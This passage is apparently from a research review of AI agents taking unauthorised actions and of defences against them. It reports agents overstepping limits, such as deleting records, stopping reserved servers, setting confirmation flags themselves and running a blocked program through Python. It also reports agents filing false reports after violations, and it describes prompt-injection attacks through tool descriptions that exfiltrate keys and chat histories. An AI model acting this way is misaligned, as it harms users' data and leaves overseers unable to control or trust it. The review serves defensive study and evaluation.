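Users and administrators also change the settings. A company can turn on approval in a kit where it is off by default, and a user can click "always allow" in a host that prompts for approval. Estimating how often destructive calls run without approval would require records of actual use, including which calls ran, what settings applied and what the user had requested. None of the source-code audits has these records.

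### Whether people read the prompts

The audits count an approval step as present even if the user approves without checking. Anthropic's published figures suggest that this is common. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. However, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they give individual commands less thought than plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

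Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a prepared environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

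Anthropic used these results to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Those circumstances could have lowered the overall rejection rate, but fatigue or habit more likely explains why it fell so much during a session.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear, for example because it named a script but not the commands inside it.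 Some reports involved both problems.

Better approval prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the underlying invoice data into a file and asks to send that file. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so a prompt that shows only the final call hides the problem.

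Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
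| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The sum of the two error rates fell from 63.3% with the short description to 45.0% with the log, which fits Dong and colleagues' argument that a check cannot separate permitted from forbidden actions without enough information. Stating the combined effect reduced the sum further, to 38.3%. But only 20 people used each type of prompt, and the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals between the log and combined-effect prompts was compatible with no effect. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two prompts.

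Even with the short description, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The better prompts also took about twice as long to read. A host that asked about every unlabelled tool would multiply that reading time, and users might stop reading the extra detail.

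Zhu and colleagues tested how well an approval step can work when the reviewer does not tire. They ran six coding agents, all using GLM-5.2, on two tasks with planted instructions. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the permission requests in place of a person.

| Setting | Checks for harmful effects that came back positive | Checks of the user's task that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews permission requests | 29.2% (105 of 360) | 77.1% |
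| The agent approves everything automatically | 95.6% (344 of 360) | 95.4% |

The reviewer prevented most of the harm but also blocked some legitimate work. Its effect depended strongly on the product. With the same reviewer and criteria, the rate of harmful effects was 0% in Qwen Code and 81.7% in Codex CLI, possibly because the products send different actions for review. The results come from only two tasks and do not show how a human reviewer would perform.

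Refusing a call may not stop the action either. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code's list of permitted commands blocked a malicious program that the planted text presented as a required check. The agent finished the legitimate work, then ran the same program through Python, which the list allowed.

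## Live tests of deletion and other high-impact actions without approval

Yao and colleagues followed their audit with live runs in which an agent could delete the wrong note. They did this because source code can show that a destructive call will run without anyone's approval, but not how often a model will make such a call.

### A planted request for a second deletion

The test used a small, purpose-built MCP server with one tool that lists notes and another that deletes them. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete an old draft. The list contained the note titles, followed by planted text telling the agent to delete a set of tax records too. This text came in four styles: a note from the account owner, AgentDojo's standard attack template, a housekeeping rule and an error message.

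The agents ran in four developer kits (the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain's MCP adapters, mcp-use and fast-agent), none of which prompts for approval by default. Five low-cost models each had 80 runs under each of three conditions.

In the "label only" condition, the server marked the deletion tool as destructive but did not require confirmation. In the other two conditions, it blocked deletion unless the call set a confirmation flag to "true". The planted text mentioned the flag in only one of these two. The table shows how many attempts were made to delete the tax records and how many succeeded.

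| Model | Label only | Flag, not mentioned in the planted text | Flag, mentioned in the planted text | Deletions in 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 of 49 | 51 of 52 | 53 of 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 of 43 | 17 of 35 | 41 of 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No attempts | No attempts | No attempts | 0 |
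| All five | 180 of 180 | 127 of 169 | 172 of 175 | 479 |

With the label only, every attempt succeeded because the server carried out any deletion it received. The models attempted the deletion in 180 of 400 runs (45%). Four models attempted it at least once, at rates ranging from 10% of runs for Gemma 4 to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. Estimating the risk of a particular agent would therefore require its model's attempt rate.

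The developer kit made little difference. Each kit accounted for between 105 and 126 of the 479 deletions, from 240 runs with these four models. This agrees with the twelve-framework test, in which most frameworks left the decision to the model.

These rates probably overstate the risk for the strongest current models. All five models tested were cheap ones, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. GPT-6 Astra almost never followed planted instructions in OpenAI's internal test. The experiment also covered only one kind of destructive action, deletion. Because the user had already asked for one deletion, the models may have been more likely to carry out a second than to make, say, an unrequested payment.

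### A flag that the model can set

When the planted text did not mention the flag, the models attempted the deletion in 169 runs, almost as many as the 180 without a flag. Deletions fell from 180 to 127, mostly because Mistral Small went from 43 to 17 and GPT-4o-mini from 80 to 58. Qwen3.7-Flash got past the flag in 51 of 52 attempts.

The models could find the flag without the attacker's help, because it appears in both the tool's schema and the message the server returns when it refuses a call. After a refusal, a model can read what is missing and try again. When the planted text mentioned the flag, only 3 of 175 attempts failed.

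Such a flag does not count as human confirmation, because a model can set it without asking the user. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 135 of its 160 runs with a flag, even though it ignored the planted text. It set the flag on its first call to delete the old draft, before the server had refused anything. The user did want that note deleted, so no harm followed, but a developer reading the server's log would have seen a confirmation that nobody had given.

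### Runs with a real approval prompt

In a separate set of runs without planted text, the user asked the agent to delete one note. The coding tool opencode and the four developer kits deleted it without asking for approval, and where the server required a flag, the model set it.

Two other coding tools, Crush and Codex CLI, showed an approval dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion. When Codex CLI ran without an interactive user, it blocked the call because nobody could approve it.

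Yao and colleagues also tested a server that asks the user a question through elicitation and refuses to act without an answer. Opencode and three of the kits could not relay the question, so the server refused. Fast-agent showed the user a form, and the note was not deleted.

These runs show that an enforced prompt can stop a call, which a label or a flag cannot do reliably. The researchers did not run Crush or Codex CLI with planted text, so the runs do not show how many of the 479 injected deletions a person would have prevented. With planted text, a user of either tool would have seen two deletion requests that differed only in the note's title, soon after asking for a deletion. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that many people would have approved both.

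### Outdated permissions in an agent's memory

In the note experiment, planted text caused the unauthorised deletions, but agents also take unauthorised actions without being attacked. One cause is out-of-date information. Many agents use a memory system, software that stores facts between sessions. When an organisation replaces a policy, some of these systems mark the old version as revoked but keep it as a record.

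Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether such systems still give agents the old policy. In the main test, two of the five systems they examined returned both the old policy and its replacement. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 did so after the researchers switched off a filter that is normally on.

They then tested nine models on nine scenarios, running each scenario ten times on both systems. In each scenario, a revoked policy allowed a harmful action and the current policy prohibited it. The agent received the text of both policies, but not their dates or status, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

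The agents chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They never chose it in 2,430 trials in which the memory system did not return the old policy. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 33.3%.

| Unsafe action | Did the system prompt forbid it? | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Send personal data to outside companies | No | 94.4% |
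| Roll back production software | No | 87.8% |
| Approve a software release | No | 77.8% |
| Grant access | No | 63.9% |
| All four | No | 81.0% |
| Delete backups | Yes | 46.1% |
| Read out a full card number | Yes | 13.9% |
| Make a transfer above the limit | Yes | 3.9% |
| Waive multi-factor authentication | Yes | 0.6% |
| Delete compliance logs | Yes | 0.0% |
| All five | Yes | 12.9% |

The rate of unsafe actions was 81.0% without a rule in the system prompt and 12.9% with one, but Shen and colleagues warn that the two groups are not a controlled comparison. They differ in their scenarios, available actions and number of irrelevant facts, and no scenario was run both with and without its rule. Models have also learned to refuse some of the forbidden actions anyway. The results therefore do not establish how much the rule reduced unsafe actions, but they do support the claim that a prohibition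 in the prompt does not reliably prevent the action.

The agents had two contradictory policies and no reliable way to tell which was current, so the 81.0% also does not show that they ignored rules they understood. The old policy came first in the search results and tended to have more absolute wording.

The backup deletion scenario accounts for 83 of the 116 unsafe choices that broke a rule in the prompt. Without that scenario, the unsafe rate across scenarios with such a rule falls to 4.6%. Its rule was the only one with an exception, for written approval from the chief information security officer, and its revoked policy was the only one that included a statement that it took precedence. Either feature could explain the high rate. The other deletion scenario, which concerned compliance logs, produced no unsafe choices in 180 trials, so the study gives no single rate for deletion.

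The main test recorded only what agents chose to do. In a follow-up with four new scenarios, Shen and colleagues gave agents decoy tools that logged each call but had no effect. Agents called a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs (17.2%), and in 5.6% of runs in the scenario about destructive commands. Because the scenarios differ from those in the main test, the lower rate does not show that agents often hold back after making an unsafe choice.

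A second opinion from another agent helped very little. In a further test, a reviewing agent used the same memory to answer separately which action the policy required. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 341 of 354 runs (96.3%). Part of the agreement arose because the first agent had saved its decision to the shared memory, where the reviewer could find it. Without that record, the two still agreed in 81.7% of such runs. A person who knew that the policy had changed would be a more independent check.

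### Acting first and asking afterwards

An agent may also take an action after reading that it is not allowed. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built 24 kinds of office and system administration task, involving things such as data exports, access rights and backups. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, which determines whether a critical action is authorised.

In the published examples, the agent's instructions require prior approval for high-impact actions, and the agent has a tool for requesting it. But the model decides whether to request it, and the simulated tools often carry out actions nobody has approved.

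In one example, the user wants to reduce a cloud computing bill. The agent, Muse-Glimmer-30B, finds that another team has reserved a group of servers for a customer demonstration and that nobody may stop them. It stops the servers anyway, then asks the other team for permission as if the servers were still running. The team refuses, and the agent reports that it could not meet the target because the team refused permission.

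| Model | Runs with a violation after the agent had read the deciding fact | Violations followed by a request for permission | False reports among those written after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3% | 43% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2% | 18% | 46% |

Multiplying the first two percentages for each model suggests that agents acted first and asked afterwards in about 0.3% to 1.3% of runs. The figure for late requests by Qwen3.8-27B is especially uncertain because it comes from 39 violations.

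Late requests are still a warning sign of a false report. Across 1,081 violations by the other three models, the final report was false 70% of the time after a late request and 8% otherwise. This gap overstates the link, because Muse-Glimmer made a large share of the late requests and gave false reports about 70% of the time with or without one. After adjusting for the model and type of task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request. A language model judged the reports, and in two blind checks about 90% of those it had marked as false were false.

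In these cases, a reviewer who saw only the request and the refusal in the log could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked. The reviewer would also need to know when the action ran. If the host enforces the prompt, this problem does not arise, because the call cannot run before the user answers.

Fayyazi and colleagues found a different pattern in records of four older commercial models doing simulated customer service. The agents made 894 changes to customers' records, 227 of which broke the company's policy. The agent told the customer something false that made the change seem permitted before 26% of those 227 changes, but never before the 667 permitted ones. In one of the violations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that a three-day-old flight booking was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it with a full refund. The simulated customer had pressed for the refund but had not planted any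 instructions.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined requests that could apply to more than one record. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after it had made an irreversible cancellation.

### Shortcuts, mistaken requests and false accusations

Agents overstep their authority much more often when a test makes the forbidden action easier than the permitted one. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each designed with a permitted route and an easier one that exceeded the agent's authority. The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57.1%.

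Cao and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept a task only if agents took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, which helps explain why their rates are so much higher than those in *The Agent Knew*. Most of the overreach was unauthorised reading of data, and a high rate of that is weak evidence that the same agent would delete files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read data it was not entitled to in 54.2% of tasks and used a forbidden tool in 18.7%.

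Users sometimes request harmful deletions themselves. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a user's request went from archiving a limited set of items to mass deletion, a sign that it might contain a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking and reported success. The deletion was not strictly unauthorised, because the user had requested it, but an approval prompt would have given the user a chance to notice any mistake.

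A user who wrongly accuses an agent of a mistake can also lead it to undo good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports an over-correction rate of 41.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 combined. The rate fell to 11.9% when software blocked destructive calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time.

Newer models may act without approval less often. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than unauthorised actions, so they do not give a rate for deletions or payments.

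### Confirmation rules that weaken with use

Agents with long-term memory can also save new habits about when to ask for approval. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested this in the personal assistant OpenClaw. They wrote 70 everyday conversations about topics such as scheduling and workflow, each with 24 user messages. They also made four versions of each conversation with one planted instruction added. After each conversation, they examined what the agent had written to its memory files.

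They rated each changed file from 0 to 3 on three questions: whether it weakened confirmation rules, widened the use of tools, or encouraged the agent to act alone. They then calculated a harm score:

score for one file = weight of the file × (confirmation + tool use + autonomy) / 3

The weight is 3 for files that strongly influence later behaviour, such as the main memory file, and 1 or 2 for the others. The total adds up the points for all changed files. A main memory file rated worst on every question therefore adds 3 × (3 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 9 points.

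| Model | Average score, ordinary conversation | Average score, one planted instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The planted instruction made little difference on average, so the ordinary messages, which appear in both versions, probably caused most of the changes.

The conversations were "ordinary" only in a qualified sense, because Xu and colleagues designed them around patterns such as gradually asking for fewer confirmations. In their worked example, the user tells the agent to handle small tasks directly, and to act first and accept corrections later. The agent saves this as a lasting default. The user did ask for fewer interruptions, so the danger is that the agent will later apply the rule to something more serious. They also expanded 50 real chatbot conversations into tests of the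 same length, which produced lower scores, but every model still made some risky changes to its memory.

The harm score rates what the agent wrote down, not what it did afterwards, so it does not measure the rate of unauthorised actions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) suggests that the two can differ widely. In its experiment, researchers repeatedly added an agent's log of its own actions to the history from which a model wrote the agent's memory. The model created 171 records of permissions whose only source was the agent's own log, compared with 4 in a control test. Yet the rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the rate of legitimate actions fell by 14.3 points.

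Hosts can also weaken approval, even if the model's memory doesn't change, because many save a user's past approvals and apply them to later calls. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) took actions that would need approval in a fresh installation and measured what share could run without asking the user after a number of harmless tasks. In Goose, the share reached 100% after a single task. Goose has no approval step by default, so this result presumably applies to users who had switched one on.

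## Results with and without added defences

Most of the attack success rates so far come from undefended baselines, which are tests where the experimenters added no filter, check or approval step. Some research groups have also run the same attacks with a defence in place. The difference between the two results can show how much the defence helps, but it depends heavily on the baseline, and conditions vary widely between tests described as "undefended".

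### What an undefended agent still has

An agent with no added defence still has some protection, because the developer trained its model to refuse some harmful instructions. The provider may also filter requests, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in the twelve-framework test. The framework can block an attack by accident, as Pydantic AI did by rejecting duplicate tool names. Testers sometimes remove protection, for example by telling the agent not to ask the user for confirmation.

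A test of seven products by Huang and colleagues shows how these layers combine. They connected each product to a server with a poisoned tool, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and observed what the product did.

| Attack | Products that let it through | What limited it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Read private files | Cursor, after the user approved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. The other three products could allow it, depending on their file permissions |
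| Record the user's tool use | Cursor | Four products blocked it. In Claude Desktop and Langflow, the tool ran only if the user prompted it |
| Create a deceptive link | Cursor | Terminal programs display only text, and Continue showed the real address on hovering |
| Download and run a script | Cursor and Cline | The model refused in four products. Langflow tried to download the script but could not run it |

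Much of the protection came from the models, and some came from features not built as defences, such as a text-only display. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used several models under its default setting. Cursor's poor results may therefore be due to its models as much as to the editor. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the general weakness as a lack of independent verification, which leaves the choice of tool entirely to the model.

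Baselines can differ just as much for the same model. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the documents and tool results of AgentDojo. Without a defence, GPT-4o followed them in 2.1% to 3.6% of cases with six kinds of wording and in 45.1% with a seventh, AgentDojo's standard template. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the instructions in tool descriptions and measured rates of 20.6% to 43.3% for GPT-4o without a defence. Liu and colleagues measured 99.7% on MCP-TDP.

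### Separating tools that may have been influenced

Shi and colleagues studied tool descriptions that lead an agent to misuse a different, trusted tool. They altered about 40% of the tools in each of AgentDojo's four settings, choosing ones that agents rarely use. Each setting had one attacker goal: sending money, forwarding emails, posting messages to a leak channel or booking a hotel.

The Tool-Guard defence uses a language model to check each tool call before it runs. It checks whether the tool fits the user's task and the steps so far, and whether the arguments, such as a recipient, come from the user's request or an earlier result. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and the agent plans the step again.

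The agent is then supposed to consider each list without seeing the other, so that a poisoned description in one cannot affect the use of a tool in the other. The planner still reads outside text, but in two portions. The paper describes two separate queries to the model, but its published prompt contains both lists and an instruction to choose from only one, which is a weaker form of separation.

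| Model | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, Tool-Guard | Honest tasks, undefended | Honest tasks, Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 2.1% | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 1.0% | 69.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% | 1.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

The honest-task columns give the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack. Each figure covers 97 tasks, so an attack success rate of 1.0% means one successful attack. When Shi and colleagues repeated the defended GPT-4o test five times, the completion rate for honest tasks had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, so GPT-4o's apparent four-point loss could be due to chance.

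The banking tasks give a separate rate for payments, which few studies report. Across the five models, undefended agents sent money to the attacker in 27 of 80 cases (34%), and agents with Tool-Guard did so in 2 (2.5%).

In a further test with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the two lists. The attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 72.2% to 55.7%. This suggests that the checks stop the attacks and the lists help the agent find another way to finish its work. Shi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures with GPT-4o to user requests that closely resembled the attacker's goal, such as summarising an article and sending it to a colleague.

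### Checking a call against the user's request

An agent may choose the right payment tool for a task and still give it the wrong account number. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a defence designed around this problem. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and states where every sensitive argument must come from. If the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, the recipient must come from that bill.

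Ordinary software then checks each proposed call against the permissions. A web page or tool result can supply a value that a permission requires, but it cannot create a new permission. If the agent needs a step that the original permissions don't cover, another model reviews the request and may add a permission for it.

| Benchmark, with Qwen3-Max | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, ToolFence | Honest tasks, undefended | Honest tasks, ToolFence |
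|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (poisoned documents and results) | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| MCPTox (poisoned descriptions) | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| Agent Security Bench (poisoned results and memories) | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| AgentLAB (text spread over many steps) | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

Results with Llama 3.3 70B were similar, and its performance on honest tasks fell by 1.0 to 2.3 points. AgentLAB remained the hardest test for both models, and 38.3% of its attacks still succeeded against Llama. Li and colleagues explain that a harmful step can look like a necessary part of the workflow, and that the reviewing model sometimes grants permissions that are too broad.

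They also removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed, using Llama and Agent Security Bench. Without the check on arguments, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add permissions, which left the set fixed, the rate was 4.8%, but agents under attack completed only 35.8% of user tasks, fewer than the 40.1% they completed with no defence.

AgentVisor uses a supervising model to decide on every call. This model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier calls, but not the raw text that the agent has read. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If any check fails, it explains the problem and the agent gets one chance to revise the call.

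With AgentDojo's standard template, AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate from 45.1% to 0.7% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 0.9% for GLM-4.7. GPT-4o completed 85.0% of honest tasks with and without AgentVisor, while GLM-4.7 went from 87.5% without it to 90.0% with it. GLM-4.7's gain may be a single task, because all of the published honest-task figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 tasks but not AgentDojo's full 97.

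The headline attack success rate of 0.65% reported by Ying and colleagues covers attacks typed by the user as well as poisoned documents. The typed attacks succeeded 83% to 97% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o and never with AgentVisor.

### Tracking where data came from

Both of these defences use a model for at least some decisions. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that uses only fixed rules. It checks whether the operator or a genuine approval from the host authorises a call, so a document's claim that the user approved something has no effect. Each approval covers exact arguments, expires after a set time and allows a limited number of uses. The gate also records the text and files the agent has read, and checks for copies of them in calls that would send data across a protected boundary.

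Zhang and colleagues ran 76 recorded attack chains without defences, once on each of two platforms, for 152 runs. They give no attack success rate for these runs and did not rerun the chains with the gate on. The 252 monitored runs used 63 other scenarios. The study therefore cannot show how much AGATE reduces successful attacks.

The agent made the targeted call at least once in all 12 business-tool scenarios on OpenCode, where the gate only recorded its findings, and in 2 of the 12 on DeepSeek Harness, where the gate could block calls. Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the gate, because the platform changed along with the setting. The counts can also include legitimate calls. Of the two on DeepSeek Harness, one was a legitimate message to the right person, and the other was a call to a simulated tool for permanently deleting mail, which went through after the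 gate had blocked an earlier attempt.

The evidence on how the gate affects legitimate tasks is also incomplete. The gate blocked at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and eight calls in total. Five of those calls reused text from a file legitimately, two were blocked because of false matches on file names, and one was blocked correctly under the configured rule. An agent can sometimes finish a task after a blocked call, so 6 of 11 is not a task failure rate.

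### Defences that did little or blocked honest work

Filters designed to detect openly malicious text can miss an instruction that resembles a tool's normal requirements. Liu and colleagues added filters based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, to two agents in MCP-TDP. Most attacks still succeeded against both models. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o and rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter may have interfered with Gemini's own refusals, but each model had only 160 runs, so the rise amounts to about three runs and could easily be chance.

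A defence that works on documents may be much less effective against tool descriptions. PromptArmor uses a language model to remove suspicious text from outside content before the agent reads it. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-Max, it reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0.8% on AgentDojo, but only from 38.1% to 22.4% on MCPTox. Filtering tool results cannot catch instructions that arrive with the tool list. Repeating the user's request to the model reduced the MCPTox rate only to 34.3%.

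Other defences stopped attacks but prevented much of the agent's ordinary work.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by Li and colleagues on AgentDojo | One model plans from the user's request alone, and another handles outside text | 21.2% to 0.0% | 66.3% to 43.1% |
| DeBERTa detector, tested by Ying and colleagues with the standard template | A small model stops the task if it detects an injection | 45.1% to 3.6% | 85.0% to 40.0% |
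| Progent, tested by Shi and colleagues | Rules restrict each tool and its arguments | 32.0% to 19.6% | 73.2% to 43.3% |

CaMeL is the clearest example here of planning without access to untrusted text. A sentence in an email cannot change its plan, which explains the 0.0% result. However, many tasks require the agent to learn something before it can decide what to do next.

AgentVisor explains why it flagged a suspicious call and lets the agent revise it. When Ying and colleagues made it block these calls without an explanation, agents facing poisoned documents completed 13.3% of user tasks, compared with 66.7% when they could revise the call. Dong and colleagues' defence against malicious skills similarly reduced agents' performance on legitimate tasks, and most attacks still succeeded.

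### Reasons to discount a large drop

AgentVisor's benefit for GPT-4o was 44 percentage points against the standard attack template and about one point against the simplest attack wording. Both measurements are correct, but a paper that used only one of these attacks would make the defence look either essential or almost pointless, depending on the attack.

Researchers often choose attacks that succeed frequently enough for a defence to show an improvement. Li and colleagues first tried a memory-poisoning test, but fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded, which made it difficult to tell defences apart. They replaced it with a harder mixture. That is sensible for ranking defences, but it also increases how far a defence can reduce the success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 candidate attack chains for part of their collection and kept the 14 that worked on at least one platform. They report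 all 40 runs, of which 20 succeeded. A rate based only on the selected chains would have been higher.

Some baselines also change from one comparison to the next. Shi and colleagues ran a new undefended test of GPT-4o alongside each of six defences. In the travel setting, the six undefended rates were 0%, 60%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 100%. The 0% and 100% came from comparisons in which they had tailored the planted text to the defence, but the other four differ by up to 30 percentage points, or 6 of 20 tasks. With baselines this variable, a small difference between two defences is weak evidence that one works better than the other.

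The ranking of these defences is uneven because Progent and DRIFT faced text written to mislead them, while Tool-Guard's main result came from attacks that did not target it. The attack success rate with DRIFT was 24.7%, slightly above the 20.6% measured without it, but DRIFT might have done better against the attacks that Tool-Guard faced.

Shi and colleagues separately tested Tool-Guard against attackers who knew how it worked. At most 2.1% of these attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which followed only 6.2% to 15.5% of the same attacks without a defence. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been a harder test. Several attack variants never succeeded in 97 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the true success rate of each of these variants could still be as high as 3.0%, at 95% confidence.

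Ying and colleagues also tried instructions aimed at AgentVisor itself, none of which worked, but they did not test automated methods that refine an attack over many attempts. ToolFence's main results come from fixed attacks not adapted to it. The large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in *BrowseSafe++* is a reason to treat ToolFence's 0.0% on AgentDojo with caution.

### What a fair comparison needs

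Both arms of a comparison should use the same cases, model version, system prompt and surrounding software, so that only the defence changes. The report should also list the protections that remain in the undefended arm. Otherwise, a provider's filter may be counted as part of the baseline in one study and as part of the defence in another.

Attack text should suit the place where it is planted, since Wang and colleagues found that text written for tool results almost never worked in tool descriptions. Every defence in a ranking should face an equally determined attacker. Researchers should run ordinary tasks with and without the defence and report how many the agent finished.

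| Condition | Tool-Guard | ToolFence | AgentVisor | AGATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attacks with and without the defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest tasks with and without the defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with it |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | Yes, on one model | Not in the main tests | Yes, but no automated refinement | No |
| Separate rate for payments or deletions | Payments | No | No | No |
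| Time per task, compared with no defence | 3.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | Not measured |

The tests of Tool-Guard, ToolFence and AgentVisor largely used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Testing current models would make these comparisons more useful, because newer models may take far fewer unauthorised actions even without a defence. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 with and without its safeguards are more current, but Anthropic chose the safeguards and published the results itself.

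Results for individual cases would help too. If both arms contain the same N cases, then:

change in attack success rate = (attacks that succeed only with the defence − attacks that succeed only without it) / N

With DRIFT, attacks succeeded in 4 more of the 97 cases than without it. DRIFT may have stopped no attacks and let in 4 new ones, or stopped 10 and let in 14. The overall rates don't show which happened, but in the second case part of the defence might be worth keeping.

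## Incidents and observations outside the laboratory

In most of the tests so far, researchers supplied the agent's data, its tools and the attacker. Reports from outside such tests cover demonstrations on commercial products, attacks on real users, and agents that destroyed data without being attacked. A well-documented case can prove that an unauthorised action is possible and show what it led to, but not how often such actions occur, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

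### Demonstrations on Cursor, WhatsApp and GitHub

In April and May 2025, Invariant Labs published five demonstrations on products that people were already using. Its researchers prepared both the attacks and the victims' accounts.

| Task and product | Where the planted text was | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers in Cursor | The description of a hostile addition tool | Passed stored credentials and a private login key to the hostile server |
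| Send an email in Cursor | The description of a hostile tool, installed beside a trusted email tool | Sent all emails to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named |
| Send a WhatsApp message in Cursor | The description of a hostile tool, changed after the user had approved it | Sent the user's chat history to the attacker |
| Use WhatsApp in Cursor, with no hostile server | A message the attacker had sent to the user | Sent the user's contacts to the attacker |
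| Review a project's open issues in Claude Desktop | An issue (a public bug report) on GitHub | Published details from the user's private projects |

In the addition test, Cursor showed the user a dialog to approve the call, but the dialog contained little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view did not show the login key in the call's arguments, so the user approved the call without being able to see what it would send.

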